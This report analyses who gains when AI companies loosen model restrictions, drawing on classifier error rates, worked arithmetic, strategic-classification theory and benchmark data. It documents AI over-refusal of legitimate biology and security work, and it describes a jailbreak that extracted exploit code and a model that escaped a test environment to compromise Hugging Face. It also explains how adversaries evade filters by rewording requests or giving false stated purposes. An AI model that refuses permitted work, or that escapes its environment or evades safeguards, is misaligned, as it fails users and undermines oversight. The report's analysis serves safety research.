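# Who benefits when AI usage restrictions are loosened

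## What does it mean to loosen an AI model's restrictions?

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, restrict what those models will do. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, or refuse to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Restrictions meant for criminals can also block people with ordinary reasons for asking, such as a biology student, a nurse checking an overdose threshold or a programmer hunting for a bug. Companies sometimes loosen their rules and filters to turn away fewer of these people, and the models then answer some requests they would previously have refused. Those requests could come mostly from people like the student and the nurse, or a good number could come from the people the restrictions were meant to stop.

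In this report, "loosening" means changing what a released model will answer, and for whom. The press sometimes uses the word differently. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* uses it for Anthropic's decision to narrow the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, which is about whether to build or release a model at all.

### Four layers of restriction

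The outermost layer of restrictions is the company's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users, among many other things, to break into computer systems without the owner's permission, design biological weapons or seek out methods of suicide. It also has exceptions, such as security research that a system's owner has authorised. Anthropic enforces the policy by monitoring use and then warning users or slowing, suspending or closing their accounts. OpenAI has a similar policy, which it last changed on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says the company occasionally revises its policy both to keep the rules from being overly restrictive and to strengthen protections, so a single revision can loosen some restrictions and tighten others.

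The second layer is in the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. OpenAI publishes a description of the behaviour it is aiming for, called the Model Spec, which contains hard rules that no user or outside developer can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Models don't always behave as the text describes. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind the text and can never cover every situation users bring. An announcement of looser rules is therefore weak evidence on its own that anyone received more answers.

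The third layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and step in when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Because classifiers are separate from the main model, a company can retrain them without changing it. Some classifiers only block, while others trigger a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model so that the user still gets a reply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a cybersecurity classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8.

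Classifiers can block requests that the written policy allows, and Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The next two classes are "dual-use", meaning that the answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. High-risk dual-use requests, such as developing a working exploit for a software flaw, are part of the daily work of both professional security testers and criminals. Low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, tend to serve defence. Benign requests include debugging and installing patches. Fable 5's classifiers aim to stop everything in the first two classes, and they also stop a large fraction of the third. They therefore block plenty of lawful work, which differs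 from crime in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and the wording of a request seldom reveals either.

The last layer is access rules for accounts. Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5 with fewer. OpenAI similarly planned to reserve its Astra model's most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Both companies also use the other layers. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse among Astra's protections.

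Relaxing one layer of restrictions may change nothing in practice. If a company's policy permits a topic but its classifier still flags that topic, users will notice no difference.

### Two kinds of error

Any system that sorts requests will make two kinds of mistake. Over-refusal, a false positive, happens when the model refuses a harmless request or a filter blocks it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains the word "kill" but is a routine question about stopping a program written in the Python language. Training a model to reject more of the dangerous prompts tends to make it reject more of the harmless ones that resemble them. Harmful compliance, a false negative, happens when the model answers a harmful request.

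Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give each error its own rate. The over-refusal rate is the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability of an unsafe output given a toxic one. The two have different denominators, which is easy to lose sight of. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter handles 10,000 requests on a sensitive subject, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 harmful:

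| | Answered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 8,910 | 990 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 90 |

The over-refusal rate is 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. The harmful compliance rate is 10 out of 100, also 10%.

Now the company wants fewer complaints. A typical classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the company blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Raising that threshold might cut the blocked harmless requests to 495 and the blocked harmful ones to 70. Over-refusal would fall to 5% and harmful compliance would rise to 30%. The new latitude, meaning the requests that get an answer only after the change, would consist of 495 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, any threshold will block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through.

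Alternatively, the company can build a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose the new one blocks 495 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones, so both error rates are now 5%. People also call this loosening because users meet fewer refusals, even though fewer harmful requests get answered overall. Some wrongdoers could still gain from the change. For example, the number of answered harmful requests could drop from ten to five because the new classifier catches eight that the old one missed but misses three that the old one caught.

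This sort of improvement does happen. Anthropic's first generation of "constitutional classifiers", which learn from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, with a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, 87% less than the original system. A first check that uses very little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't by itself cause a refusal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and that no attack produced answers to all eight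 target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The refusal rate comes from real users, but the robustness result comes from testers, who may not behave like real attackers. The 0.05% refusal rate is also an average over all harmless traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with weapons or pathogens. The rate could be far higher for someone who asks mainly about viruses.

Comparisons across models also show that over-refusal and harmful compliance need not move in opposite directions. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B over-refused 0.80% of the time and complied harmfully 0.16% of the time. Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, so its frequent refusals did not make it safe. DeepSeek-R1-7B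 hardly ever over-refused (0.26%) but produced unsafe output for 29.71% of toxic prompts. These are mostly small models, and other AI models graded the responses, with considerable disagreement over what counted as harmful.

### The safety margin

Because classifiers miss some harmful requests, a company may block more than it believes to be dangerous. Anthropic calls the extra blocked requests a safety margin. They are probably harmless, but blocking them means that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and acknowledged that users would find the result frustrating.

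The margin also serves as a buffer against jailbreaks. Shortly after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It judged that the jailbreak had unlocked only behaviour within the margin. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with weaker models. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and, by its own account, flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

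This complicates any later decision to shrink the margin. Even if every newly allowed request were harmless, a jailbreak of the same strength would then reach further into the material the restrictions are meant to block.

### Ways to loosen

In the simplest kind of loosening, a company rewrites a rule or retrains a filter, and every account gets a wider range of answers. Anthropic did this in August 2026 when it changed Fable 5's biology classifier.

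A company can also loosen restrictions by stated purpose, so that the model helps a user who says, for instance, that they are testing their own network. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model has only the current exchange to go on, which seldom shows who the user really is, what they want or what they will do with the answer. Verified access is stricter, because the company checks a user's identity and profession before it adjusts the safeguards. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

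The remaining form of loosening changes the model's answers but not who receives them. Older safety training taught models to judge a request and then either comply in full or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which it describes in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. Training penalizes output that breaks safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches. Otherwise it rewards helpfulness, which can include refusing and suggesting safe alternatives. As a result, the model often gives a partial answer. This loosens restrictions for users whom the older model would have refused, but tightens them for those it would have answered in full. In OpenAI's example, a technical question about igniting fireworks, the older model assumed the user meant no harm and answered in full, while GPT-5 withheld the specifics and offered general guidance.

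### Who might be asking

Five types of user matter in deciding who benefits. Ordinary users ask about health, schoolwork, code or the news and touch on sensitive topics by accident. Professionals such as virologists, doctors and security testers ask about sensitive topics because their work requires it. People at risk of harming themselves are a separate type because the person asking is also the person in danger, so an answer may harm them. The Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025) gives self-harm instructions as an example of how an assistant could cause harm simply by doing what it is told.

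The other two types are malicious. A low-skill adversary lacks the expertise to do the harm without help. A sophisticated adversary, such as a state intelligence service or an established criminal group, has skill, money or organisation.

The types overlap, since a doctor may be suicidal and a security tester may also be an extortionist. Skill also varies by subject, so an accomplished hacker can be a novice in biology. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks similarly scores expertise in cyberattack separately from expertise in manipulating language models, because a technique can require a lot of one and little of the other. Outside the verified programmes, companies rarely know which type of user they are dealing with, because they see only an account and some text.

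### Three rival answers

Many security practitioners hold that restrictions hinder only legitimate users. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for the disadvantage defenders face when a model refuses to analyze malware for them. Attackers avoid it by choosing an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, or by removing the refusals from one that does. The group's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate the break-in, and the staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. If Talos is right, nearly all the benefit of loosening restrictions goes to legitimate users, because attackers already have what they need.

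That argument depends on how good the freely available substitutes are. Talos thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But Anthropic claimed at the end of June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If so, an attacker who has to use another model loses a real advantage.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that sophisticated actors are well placed to exploit ambiguity in biology, where legitimate research can look alarming. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood pressure drug captopril, and making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen. The company argues that capable wrongdoers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. On this view, loosening restrictions on borderline dual-use requests most benefits the people best able to fake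 a reason for making them. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment is good evidence that such actors exist, but little evidence of how often they disguise requests to a chatbot.

Researchers who run trials with novices give a third answer, that unskilled people benefit most. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard computer-based problems to people with little biological training. Some participants had AI models and others had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI is widening the pool of people who can draw on expert biological knowledge. On this account, a novice with bad intentions gains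 the most from every extra answer, because an expert has less to gain from a model that explains the basics.

In the same trial, 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their gains came with the restrictions in place, so it is hard to say how much more they would have gained without them. Zhang and colleagues take the figure as a reason for much stronger guardrails, unless developers can show that their models don't make dangerous biology easier. Someone who agrees with Talos could take it as a sign that the guardrails were mostly stopping other people.

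## How can one work out who captures the new latitude?

The three answers depend on different facts: what attackers can already get elsewhere, who can talk their way past a rule, and how much a model adds to what a novice could do before. All three could be right, and some arithmetic helps show who would gain if they were.

### Counting new answers

Take a single type of user, and let n be the number of requests from that type that the company currently blocks. When the company loosens its rule, a fraction p of those requests gets through. Some of the people behind them already had their answer, though. They had reworded the question until the model gave in, or asked a different model, or found the answer in a textbook. Let a be the fraction of requests that already had a comparable answer by some such route. Loosening saves these users some trouble but tells them nothing new, so

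new answers = n × p × (1 − a)

A company might block 1,000 requests from some group. If a new rule allows half of them, and the group already had answers to 40% of those, the group gains 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 300 answers. Multiplying that by the average harm per answer gives the added harm. The formula is this report's own illustration, and no company publishes the figures needed to use it.

Honest users will nearly always get the most new answers because there are so many of them. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a group gains disproportionately, meaning that its share of the new answers is larger than its share of the blocked requests. For example, a group that sends 1% of the blocked requests and gets 3% of the new answers has gained disproportionately. This happens exactly when the group's p × (1 − a) is higher than the average over all blocked requests.

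Companies could report n most easily, at least as a total. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, give a refusal rate of 0.05% but don't divide it by type of user. Anthropic calls the material in its biology safety margin "very likely benign", which suggests that honest people send most of the requests blocked there, but Anthropic gives no count.

The closest thing to a published measure of *a* is the "capability gain" score in Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing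 in both cases, so *a* can rise even when a company's rules and models don't change.

Anthropic also applies this idea when it decides what to block. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic considers finding easier ones low-risk. If a company loosens restrictions only on requests that other tools already answer, those requests have a high *a*, and attackers should gain little.

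### A worked example

Suppose a company blocks a million requests on a sensitive subject. Honest users, both ordinary people and professionals, send 990,000 of them, low-skill adversaries send 9,000, and sophisticated adversaries send 1,000. The example leaves out people at risk of harming themselves, who would need to be counted separately.

The company then drops the block, so p is 1 for everyone. Suppose only 10% of the honest requests already had an answer, because most honest people gave up after the refusal. The figure is 30% for low-skill adversaries and 90% for sophisticated ones, who have other models and working jailbreaks. Honest users gain 891,000 answers, low-skill adversaries 6,300 and sophisticated adversaries 100. The sophisticated group sent 0.1% of the blocked requests but gets about 0.01% of the new answers.

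Suppose that an answer leads to no harm from an honest user, one unit of harm from a low-skill adversary and 100 units from a sophisticated one, who is much better able to act on it. The low-skill group then adds 6,300 units of harm and the sophisticated group adds 10,000, or about 61% of the total. Sophisticated adversaries therefore cause most of the added harm, even though they barely benefit from the change when measured by the number of answers. This conclusion depends heavily on the guess of 100, since the two groups would tie if each answer to a sophisticated adversary led to 63 units of harm.

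If the old safeguards had worked well against skilled attackers, *a* for the sophisticated group might be 20% instead of 90%. The group would then gain 800 answers, eight times as many as in the 90% case, but still slightly less than its 0.1% share.

Now suppose a stays at 90%, but instead of dropping the block, the company lets the model answer anyone who states a legitimate purpose. Honest users may do badly on this test because they don't know it exists. A nurse who asks about an overdose threshold, for example, may not think to mention that she is a nurse. Suppose the test passes 20% of honest requests, 10% of requests from low-skill adversaries, and 95% of requests from sophisticated adversaries, who have prepared a cover story. The sophisticated group then gains 95 answers out of 178,925, about half its share, even though the test strongly favors it.

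If both changes apply, the sophisticated group gains 760 answers out of 179,590, which is over four times its share.

| | Honest | Low-skill | Sophisticated | Sophisticated share of new answers | Sophisticated share of added harm | Harm per 1,000 honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block dropped | 891,000 | 6,300 | 100 | 0.01% | 61% | 18 |
| Block dropped, safeguards had held | 891,000 | 6,300 | 800 | 0.09% | 93% | 97 |
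| Stated-purpose rule | 178,200 | 630 | 95 | 0.05% | 94% | 57 |
| Stated-purpose rule, safeguards had held | 178,200 | 630 | 760 | 0.42% | 99% | 430 |

There is a shortcut that explains all four rows. Honest users send 99% of the blocked requests, so the average of p × (1 − a) is close to their own figure. Sophisticated adversaries therefore gain disproportionately when, roughly,

(their p ÷ honest p) > (honest 1 − a) ÷ (their 1 − a)

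If 90% of their requests already had answers, the right-hand side is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, so they must be nine times as likely as honest users to pass the new rule. If 20% did, they must be 1.125 times as likely. The stated-purpose rule makes them 4.75 times as likely, which is enough only in the second case.

With figures like these, sophisticated adversaries gain more than their share only if the safeguards had been stopping them and the new test is easier for them to pass than for honest people. There can be exceptions at extreme values. An adversary with no other route (a = 0) would gain slightly more than their share even from a plain unblocking. The same is true of an adversary with plenty of other routes if only one honest request in ten passed the stated-purpose rule.

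The last column shows a different problem with the stated-purpose rule. Compared with dropping the block, the rule cuts total harm by 38% but honest users' new answers by 80%, so each new answer to an honest user comes with about three times as much harm. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much those answers are worth, which the formula doesn't measure. The formula also holds n fixed, but honest people who had stopped asking may come back after a loosening, and adversaries may switch from other models.

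### From answers to harm

The harm term is the crudest part of the calculation because it treats every answer as if it did damage on its own. A serious attack usually needs many answers over weeks or months. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful version, in which a hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards in place, adds little risk of some large-scale harm. The yearly risk is the expected number of attempts, times the damage from a successful one, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this risk with and without the assistant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the (1 − a) in the formula above.

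In this model, safeguards delay the attacker. Hired testers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 days of work with an unrestricted model gives a novice a 10% chance of success, and that evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. Reaching that 10% chance then takes 90 days, so anyone who would give up after two months never reaches it. If the company loosens its rules and evasion takes only 20 days, that person reaches it on day 50. Someone prepared to spend a year would have reached it anyway. Whether an adversary has another route therefore looks more like a matter of degree, since a patient one can still use a slow jailbreak but needs more time.

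Clymer and colleagues model only novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They assume that the assistant can add serious risk only through novices. Their model would therefore leave out the sophisticated adversaries who cause most of the harm in the worked example. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

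In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly stop working, and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because misuse attempts take time to finish. That delay depends on the settings chosen for the simulation. But if serious misuse takes months, a few weeks without incident after a company loosens its rules is weak evidence that nobody dangerous benefited.

### When people adapt to the classifier

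The pass rate p is hard to determine because people change what they write once they learn what gets through. The theory of this behavior is called strategic classification, and its basic model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper's opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts how well the child will do at school, so a school might want to use it when choosing pupils. But parents who find out can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

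Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change their input from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes the change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants its verdict to match the truth about the original input x.

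The school can anticipate the cheating and raise the bar. Suppose children from homes with at least 50 books are the ones who will do well, and any family would buy up to 40 more books to win a place. If the school asks for 90, only families that start with at least 50 can get there. The school now makes no mistakes, but a family that starts with 50 has to buy 40 useless books to get a place its child already deserved.

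Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the "social burden", defined as the average cost that deserving people must bear to be accepted. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that if an institution makes its decisions more accurate by raising its threshold against gaming, the social burden always rises. For an AI company, the burden would be the time honest users spend rewording requests, explaining themselves or looking elsewhere, and a looser threshold reduces it.

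The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues show that a stricter threshold widens the gap in burden between two groups if the deserving members of one group look less deserving, or if that group finds it harder to adapt. They checked the first condition on 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so under a simple assumption about how hard scores are to improve, each rise in the threshold burdened the Black borrowers more. Virologists may be in a similar position with a biology classifier, since their honest requests look more dangerous than a schoolteacher's. If so, lowering the threshold far enough to let their requests through should help them more than the teacher.

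*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a decision-maker who must apply one rule to two groups, one of which can adapt to it more easily. The best available rule then wrongly accepts some members of that group and wrongly rejects some members of the other. The group that adapts easily might be students who can afford tutoring for admissions tests. Adversaries and honest users can differ in the same way. Under a stated-purpose rule, sophisticated adversaries could adapt easily by giving a fluent cover story, while the nurse who didn't explain herself gets rejected. This could produce pass rates like 95% and 20%.

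Hu and colleagues find cases where the decision-maker subsidises the disadvantaged group's costs and both groups end up worse off, because the subsidy also changes the decision-maker's best rule. A company could run into the same problem if it taught honest users how to phrase sensitive requests and then demanded more of everyone.

### Declining to decide, and checking

Besides answering or refusing a request, a company can ask a clarifying question or pass the request to a human reviewer. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) study a classifier that can decline to decide.

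In the paper's main example, people are spread evenly along a scale from −2 to 2, and those above zero deserve acceptance. Each person is willing to move at most one unit along the scale. A wrong decision adds 1 to the classifier's loss, and an abstention adds 0.3. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to zero and gets in, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong and the average loss is 0.25. If the classifier instead abstains on everyone who appears between −1 and 1, an undeserving person would have to move more than one unit to be accepted, so none of them tries. The classifier abstains on the quarter of people between −1 and 0, and the average loss falls to 0.075. Deserving people between 0 and 1, who were previously accepted without moving, now have to move up to 1 to avoid an abstention.

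Abstention only works if it is hard for people to move along the scale. When they can easily cross all of it, abstention doesn't reduce the loss at all, and undeserving people may even manipulate more than before. An adversary can state a false purpose in one sentence, and can answer the company's clarifying question about as easily if that question is just "what is this for?"

Checking the answer could make more difference. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a decision-maker who can audit claims and punish false ones. In its example, a rejected applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs a further 2, including the lost acceptance. With a 5% chance of detection, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0 on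 average, so the applicant earns the credential.

A profession that a user types into a chat is unverified, like the asset figure that nobody checks. Identity checks make a false claim more likely to be detected, and account bans penalize it, though a ban does little to deter someone with ten spare accounts. Audits can also wrongly accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and little checking, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would prefer milder penalties and more checking.

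### How well the theory fits AI refusals

Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone knows the rule. AI companies publish their policies and some of the categories they block, but not the classifiers themselves. This secrecy gives limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. People can adapt even to a rule that nobody has written down. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, look at words that readers associate with AI writing, such as "delve". These words became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT came out and then declined, perhaps because writers noticed readers' growing suspicion of them.

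Learning a hidden rule still takes effort, and some people have more reason to make that effort than others. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An organised criminal group could share tips on gaming an AI classifier in the same way, but someone with a single question about their medication probably won't.

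The assumption that people lose something by changing what they submit holds for some requests but not others. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to malicious software defeats the purpose of sending it. Someone who wants working ransomware can avoid the word "ransomware" but still has to ask for code that locks up another person's files. With a dual-use request, there may be nothing to remove, because the honest and the malicious user want the same answer. Lying about purpose is therefore most useful for dual-use requests, where a company has most reason to ask about it.

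Contestant also gets only one try in the basic model, but a chatbot user can keep trying. Suppose a blocked request has a 30% chance of getting through each time the user rewords it, and the attempts are independent. An honest user who tries once has a p of 30%. An adversary who tries ten times has a p of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, without being any better at disguise. Companies can narrow this difference by watching for repeated attempts and suspending accounts, if the adversary can't easily open new ones.

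Hardt and colleagues' game fits AI restrictions least well after a rejection. A rejected Contestant has nowhere else to go, but a user refused by one chatbot can try another, download an open-weight model or ask a colleague. Strategic classification can therefore help to estimate p but not a, which matters because changing a from 90% to 20% in the worked example multiplied the sophisticated group's gain by eight.

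## Which legitimate users are wrongly refused today?

The worked example treated honest users as a single group that sends 99% of the blocked requests, but refusals fall very unevenly within that group. Chatbots rarely refuse people who use them for everyday matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on 100,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3% of the messages, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals were probably right, since WildChat's compilers removed toxic messages but may have missed a few.

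People whose questions resemble a wrongdoer's have a harder time. Without company figures for each type of user, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks.

### How over-refusal benchmarks work

An over-refusal benchmark is a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Researchers send each prompt to a model and report the share it refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models this way with four sets of prompts, some of which also contain harmful requests. They collected over 7.1 million replies and had two AI models judge each one. They report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, although their appendix lists a lower rate, 0.04%, for Mistral-7B.

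The two judges agreed closely about over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (r = 0.356). One put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The over-refusal rates are therefore more reliable than the harmful-compliance rates, though they depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Airavata, the model at the top of that range, refused only 1.56% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older benchmark. Teuken-7B refused more on XSTest (11.11%) than on OR-Bench (4.62%).

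XSTest started this line of research. It has 250 hand-written safe prompts, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), and it showed that models react to surface cues. For example, when asked about killing a Python process, Llama-2 declined to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". OR-Bench then extended the approach to 80,000 prompts.

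Neither benchmark reveals much about the best current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on 5,914 benign prompts from these and similar benchmarks. By August 2026 the models refused so few prompts from the classic benchmarks that the scores barely distinguished them. The requests they still refused tended to ask for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. When Jordan rewrote 265 of these as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. The prompts included some controversial ones, so some of the original refusals may have been justified. Still, students who want to understand a subject seem to be refused less often than practitioners who need something they can use.

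Benchmarks usually test only one wording of each request. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) paraphrased 2,000 benchmark prompts to produce about 10,000, then looked for cases where a model refused one wording and answered a near-equivalent. Half of the refusals by Llama 2 13B (50.13%) passed their threshold for serious inconsistency, compared with 6.10% for GPT-4o mini. Their filter let through fairly loose paraphrases, so some pairs may have differed in meaning. But if wording matters this much, honest users who give up after one refusal miss answers they could have got by rewording the request.

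### Why the correlation says little about loosening one model

Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across different models, often from different makers. A company that loosens its restrictions is changing one model, so the finding doesn't show that the company can cut refusals without making that model less safe.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a method from signal detection theory that helps here. It separates how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, called d′, from where the model sets its bar for refusing, called c. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

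d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 97.7% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones. Its d′, which measures how well it tells the two apart, is 3, and its c, the threshold for refusing, is −0.5. If the company raises c to 0 without improving the model's judgement, the model refuses 93.3% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones. It now refuses less than half as many harmless requests as before, but it answers almost three times as many harmful ones, 6.7% instead of 2.3%. A rival's model with a d′ of 4 could refuse the same 6.7% of harmless requests and answer only 0.6% of harmful ones.

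Models from different makers differ in both judgement (d′) and strictness (c). Better judgement reduces both kinds of error, while a stricter bar reduces harmful compliance but increases wrongful refusals. Across models, these differences can cancel out to a correlation near zero between the two error rates, even if every company faces a trade-off with its own model. The correlation also depends on which models a researcher picks. As Weidener and colleagues note, OR-Bench found that safer models over-refused more, across 32 models from eight families.

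The audit's appendix has examples of both patterns. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave unsafe output for 0.30% of the toxic ones. Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe output for 4.36%, which looks like a lower threshold for answering. Between Qwen-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, refusals of harmless prompts barely changed (0.85% and 0.80%), while unsafe output for toxic prompts fell from 4.30% to 0.16%, which looks like better judgement. Neither pair isolates the effect of loosening restrictions, because the models were trained separately and the two Llamas also differ greatly in size.

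### Biologists

RefusalBench covers only the design of proteins by computer. It has 47 sets of three requests, and within each set the task stays the same while the target changes. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to the human protein EGFR, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Weidener and colleagues call these three levels benign, borderline and dual-use. In May 2026 they sent each of the 141 requests to 19 models five times, and three other models classified the replies.

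The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. A third of the prompts are benign, so the strictest model must have refused more than four-fifths of the benign ones, even if it refused all the others. Some biologists with requests at the dual-use level may also be wrongly refused, because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

How often a model refused was a poor guide to how well it told dual-use prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how well its refusals separated the two, with 1 as a perfect score. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better than they were at catching dual-use requests.

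The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with other providers' models, though the plausible range is about 6 to 78 once the analysis accounts for the small number of models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in much the same form, so Weidener and colleagues suspect that the refusals come more from the company's access route than from the models themselves. If so, Anthropic could help biologists by retraining a filter, as it did for Fable 5 in August, after these tests.

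Refusals are also more disruptive when a model is running a chain of scientific programs. A person can reword a refused request, but an automated chain that predicts a structure, designs a sequence and then simulates the result may stop.

### Security defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Benchmark requests are usually invented. Everyone asking was a defender in a sanctioned contest, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

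The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate varied much more by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weak settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

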